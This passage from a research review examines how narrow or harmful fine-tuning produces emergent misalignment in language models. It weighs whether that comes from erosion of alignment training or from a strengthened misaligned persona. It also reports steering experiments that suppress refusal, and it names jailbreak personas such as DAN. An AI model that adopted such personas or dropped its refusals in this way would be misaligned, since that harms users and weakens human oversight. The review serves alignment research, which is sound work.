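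Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A model that rarely gives a harmful answer has few chances to be rewarded for one. Holding the refusal direction might therefore slow emergent misalignment under reinforcement learning, even if it did nothing when the model was copying written examples.

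### Erosion or amplification?

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposed that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier alignment training rather than teaching it anything malicious. The behaviour of the base model then returns. Harmful fine-tuning could erode the same training, so this account would favour a shared mechanism.

To test the idea, Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model fine-tuned on insecure code. Giordani ran all three on the same insecure-code examples. Subtracting the base model's average activity from the chat model's gave an "alignment direction" at each layer. The insecure-code model's coordinate along this direction stayed near the chat model's in the early layers but moved back towards the base model's in deeper layers.

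Giordani then identified the main changes that chat training had made to activity in the final layer, first on insecure code and then on toxic chat responses. The second-largest change for code closely resembled the largest change for toxic text. Giordani concluded that one internal safeguard suppresses both, so weakening it by fine-tuning on insecure code also releases toxic behaviour.

Both results lack an important control. The comparison didn't include a model fine-tuned on secure code, so any fine-tuning on code might cause the movement towards the base model. The shared component might be something that chat training does to all text, such as giving it an assistant's tone. Giordani argues that such a general effect would be the largest component in both datasets. But chat training may also have a larger effect specific to code, which would make the general effect the second-largest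 component.

A third result may be partly an artefact. Giordani compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the educational version, which has identical answers, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. But the calculation first subtracted an average from the gradients. If that average was taken over both datasets, subtracting it would make the gradients look more opposed than they were. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, but subtracting their average of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

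Drake and Eberstadt ran the missing secure-code control. They built a similar alignment axis by subtracting the base model's activations from the chat model's, and measured how each fine-tune moved along that axis and along the persona direction. A negative cosine between a fine-tune's shift and the alignment axis means the model moved back towards the base model.

| Fine-tune of the chat model | Cosine with alignment axis | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
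|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| LoRA, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, insecure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, secure code | −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.07 | 0.2% |

All four models moved back towards the base model by a similar proportion, but only one became noticeably misaligned, and it was the only one that moved towards the persona. The base-model and persona axes were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.04 in the chat model, so the persona measurement was not just detecting the erosion of chat training. LoRA on insecure code also moved the base model towards the persona, with a cosine of +0.15, even though the base model had no chat training to erode.

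Erosion along this axis is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment. It is also by far the larger of the two changes. Its cosine of −0.75 accounts for 56% of the squared length of the model's internal movement, while the other change's cosine of +0.11 accounts for about 1%, so Giordani could easily have seen only the larger one.

Drake and Eberstadt's experiment has weaknesses too. They derived the persona direction from misaligned LoRA models, including some of the models in the comparison, which favours a positive result. They also trained every model on plain text without the usual chat markers. This may have pushed the chat models towards the base model regardless of what the text contained, which would make erosion look more widespread than it is. Some work, including *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), still adopts the explanation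 in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, but Drake and Eberstadt's controls make amplification the better explanation for these models.

### Why the alignment axis is not the refusal direction

This result is not necessarily about refusal, even though chat training is also where a model learns to refuse. The alignment axis comes from comparing two models on the same text, while the refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of request in the same model.

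Suppose the base model's average activity is $h$ on harmful requests and $b$ on harmless ones. Chat training adds a general shift $g$ to both, covering things like tone and format, and a further shift $s$ to harmful requests only. On ordinary text, the alignment axis is just $g$. The refusal direction comes from

$$(h + g + s) - (b + g) = (h - b) + s,$$

where $g$ has cancelled out. Fine-tuning could therefore undo much of $g$ and leave the difference between harmful and harmless requests unchanged.

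The usual refusal direction seems specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, rather than representing refusal in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with a direction built only from harmless requests, some of which the model refuses and some it answers. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine of about 0.1.

Erosion could still affect refusal. If $g$ lies partly along the refusal direction, losing $g$ would lower the refusal coordinate on every request, and harmful requests might fall below the level at which the model refuses. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of uniform shift after harmful fine-tuning. So we can infer little from the erosion measurements about what would happen if researchers held the refusal direction fixed during narrow fine-tuning.

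### Jailbreak personas

The best evidence of a link between the two failures is that, in chat data, the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o activates strongly on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Users write these prompts to get past refusals, so the persona that training on bad advice strengthens is related to the one that users invoke to make a model comply.

After reinforcement learning for wrong answers, the misaligned reasoning models sometimes named such characters in their written reasoning, including "AntiGPT", an "edgy persona" and "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now", from a well-known jailbreak). Models rewarded for correct advice mentioned alternative personas on far fewer prompts.

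Vetter and colleagues found the same association in four open models. Training on subtly harmful advice, compared with good advice, strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play. It weakened features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, and the researchers sorted the features by hand from short descriptions, but the same groups appeared in every model.

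Strengthening some of the weakened features reduced misalignment, as described earlier. For example, strengthening a Qwen feature for safety and consent warnings cut misaligned answers from 20.7% to 2.5% in a model trained on bad medical advice. This is the main reason to think that holding refusal-related activity in place could reduce emergent misalignment. The evidence is only moderate because a feature for safety warnings is not the refusal direction, and restoring a feature after training doesn't show that training had to weaken it to cause misalignment.

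The jailbreak features are even weaker evidence about harmful fine-tuning. A feature can activate on a jailbreak because it detects that kind of text, without causing the model to comply. Even if the persona does cause a model to comply with a jailbreak prompt, fine-tuning on harmful answers may remove refusal in some other way.

### Can a persona switch off refusal?

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) tested this in finished models by deriving a persona direction from instructions to be compliant and adding it at layer 20. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the drop in Llama came from degenerate outputs rather than compliance, since 56% of its outputs were degenerate and only 42% bypassed refusal.

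Zhong and Li then kept adding the persona direction but also projected it out. In Llama, projecting it out at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%, and doing so at layer 22 brought it back to 85.9%. Projecting out a random direction at layer 22 left refusal at 1.6%. They conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. But projecting out the persona direction at layer 20 removes what they had just added there, and projecting out a random direction would be unlikely to do the same. A better control would have been to add a random direction of the same length instead of the persona direction and check whether the model still refused.

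The persona and refusal directions also overlap slightly, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li consider this too small to explain the effect. But they added a vector three times their reference length, so the overlap alone lowered the refusal coordinate by 0.54 reference lengths in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. That could account for some of the lost refusals.

Their experiment shows that changing a model's persona can plausibly suppress refusal, but it is weak evidence about harmful fine-tuning. Telling a model to be compliant is close to telling it not to refuse, and a compliant persona isn't necessarily malicious.

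Tang and colleagues come closer to answering this question because they intervened during training. Fine-tuning on made-up facts damaged refusal far more than fine-tuning on flattery did. Llama gave harmful answers to 61% of harmful requests after training on made-up facts, compared with 8% after training on flattery, and both Qwen models showed the same pattern. As described earlier, adding the hallucination direction during training prevented much of this damage. So a trait direction can affect how much refusal a model loses, even when the training data isn't about harmful requests.

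The result is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers didn't test a random direction, and they didn't measure how often the original models answered harmful requests, so we don't know what fraction of the increase in compliance was blocked. Protection was also uneven in the Qwen models, where attack success fell close to zero on two benchmarks but the models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of unsafe requests on a third. The hallucination direction may also overlap with refusal, since a model that makes up an answer hasn't declined to give one.

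Some evidence suggests that harmful fine-tuning changes more than refusal. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) reports that this fine-tuning produced about as much harmful compliance as removing the refusal direction, but changed the model's other behaviour and internal activity more widely. A change of persona could be part of that wider change, or a side effect with no influence on refusal.

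### The likely results of the missing experiments

Holding the refusal direction fixed during narrow fine-tuning would probably block little of the emergent misalignment. Refusal rates change only slightly in most models, and models that never learned to refuse also become misaligned. A partial block is possible, especially in models like Ministral that lose some refusals, or if the constraint also preserves the safety features that Vetter and colleagues found weakened. It would be surprising if the constraint blocked nearly all of the misalignment, as the best persona constraints do.

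The effect of blocking the persona direction during harmful fine-tuning is harder to predict. Blocking a direction for general malice would probably do little to preserve refusal, because the jailbroken models lost refusal without becoming nearly as malicious as the insecure-code models. Blocking a wider set of persona features, including those for an "uncensored" assistant, might preserve it better. But the more closely such a feature represents compliance itself, the less we could learn from the result about a shared persona, because compliance is what the harmful examples teach.

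These predictions rest on correlations and on experiments on finished models, which can't distinguish the possible causes. Suppose harmful fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal coordinate from 5 to 1 and raises its persona coordinate from 2 to 4. The stronger persona may have suppressed refusal, the loss of refusal may have strengthened the persona, or the training data may have changed each separately. All three would produce the same measurements, but clamping the persona coordinate at 2 during fine-tuning would keep refusal near 5 only in the first case. Steering a finished model can show that a strong enough persona suppresses refusal, but not that fine-tuning removes refusal that way.
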